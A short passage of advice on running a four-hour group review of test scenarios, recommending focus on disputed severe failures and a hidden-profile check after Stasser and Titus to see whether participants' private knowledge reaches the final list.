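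Four hours is too short to discuss 60 scenarios properly. The group should spend its time on severe failures that people disagree about, and leave two or three people to sort the rest afterwards. For a small update, the private lists and the rule for uneasy testers may be enough.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and methods that work separately may work less well together when people are tired. A developer can run a small test based on Stasser and Titus's design. Before the session, the organiser gives one participant a true and important fact about the test set-up that no other participant knows, and asks her to treat it like anything else she has learned at work. If the fact doesn't reach the final list, the session probably missed other participants' private knowledge too.
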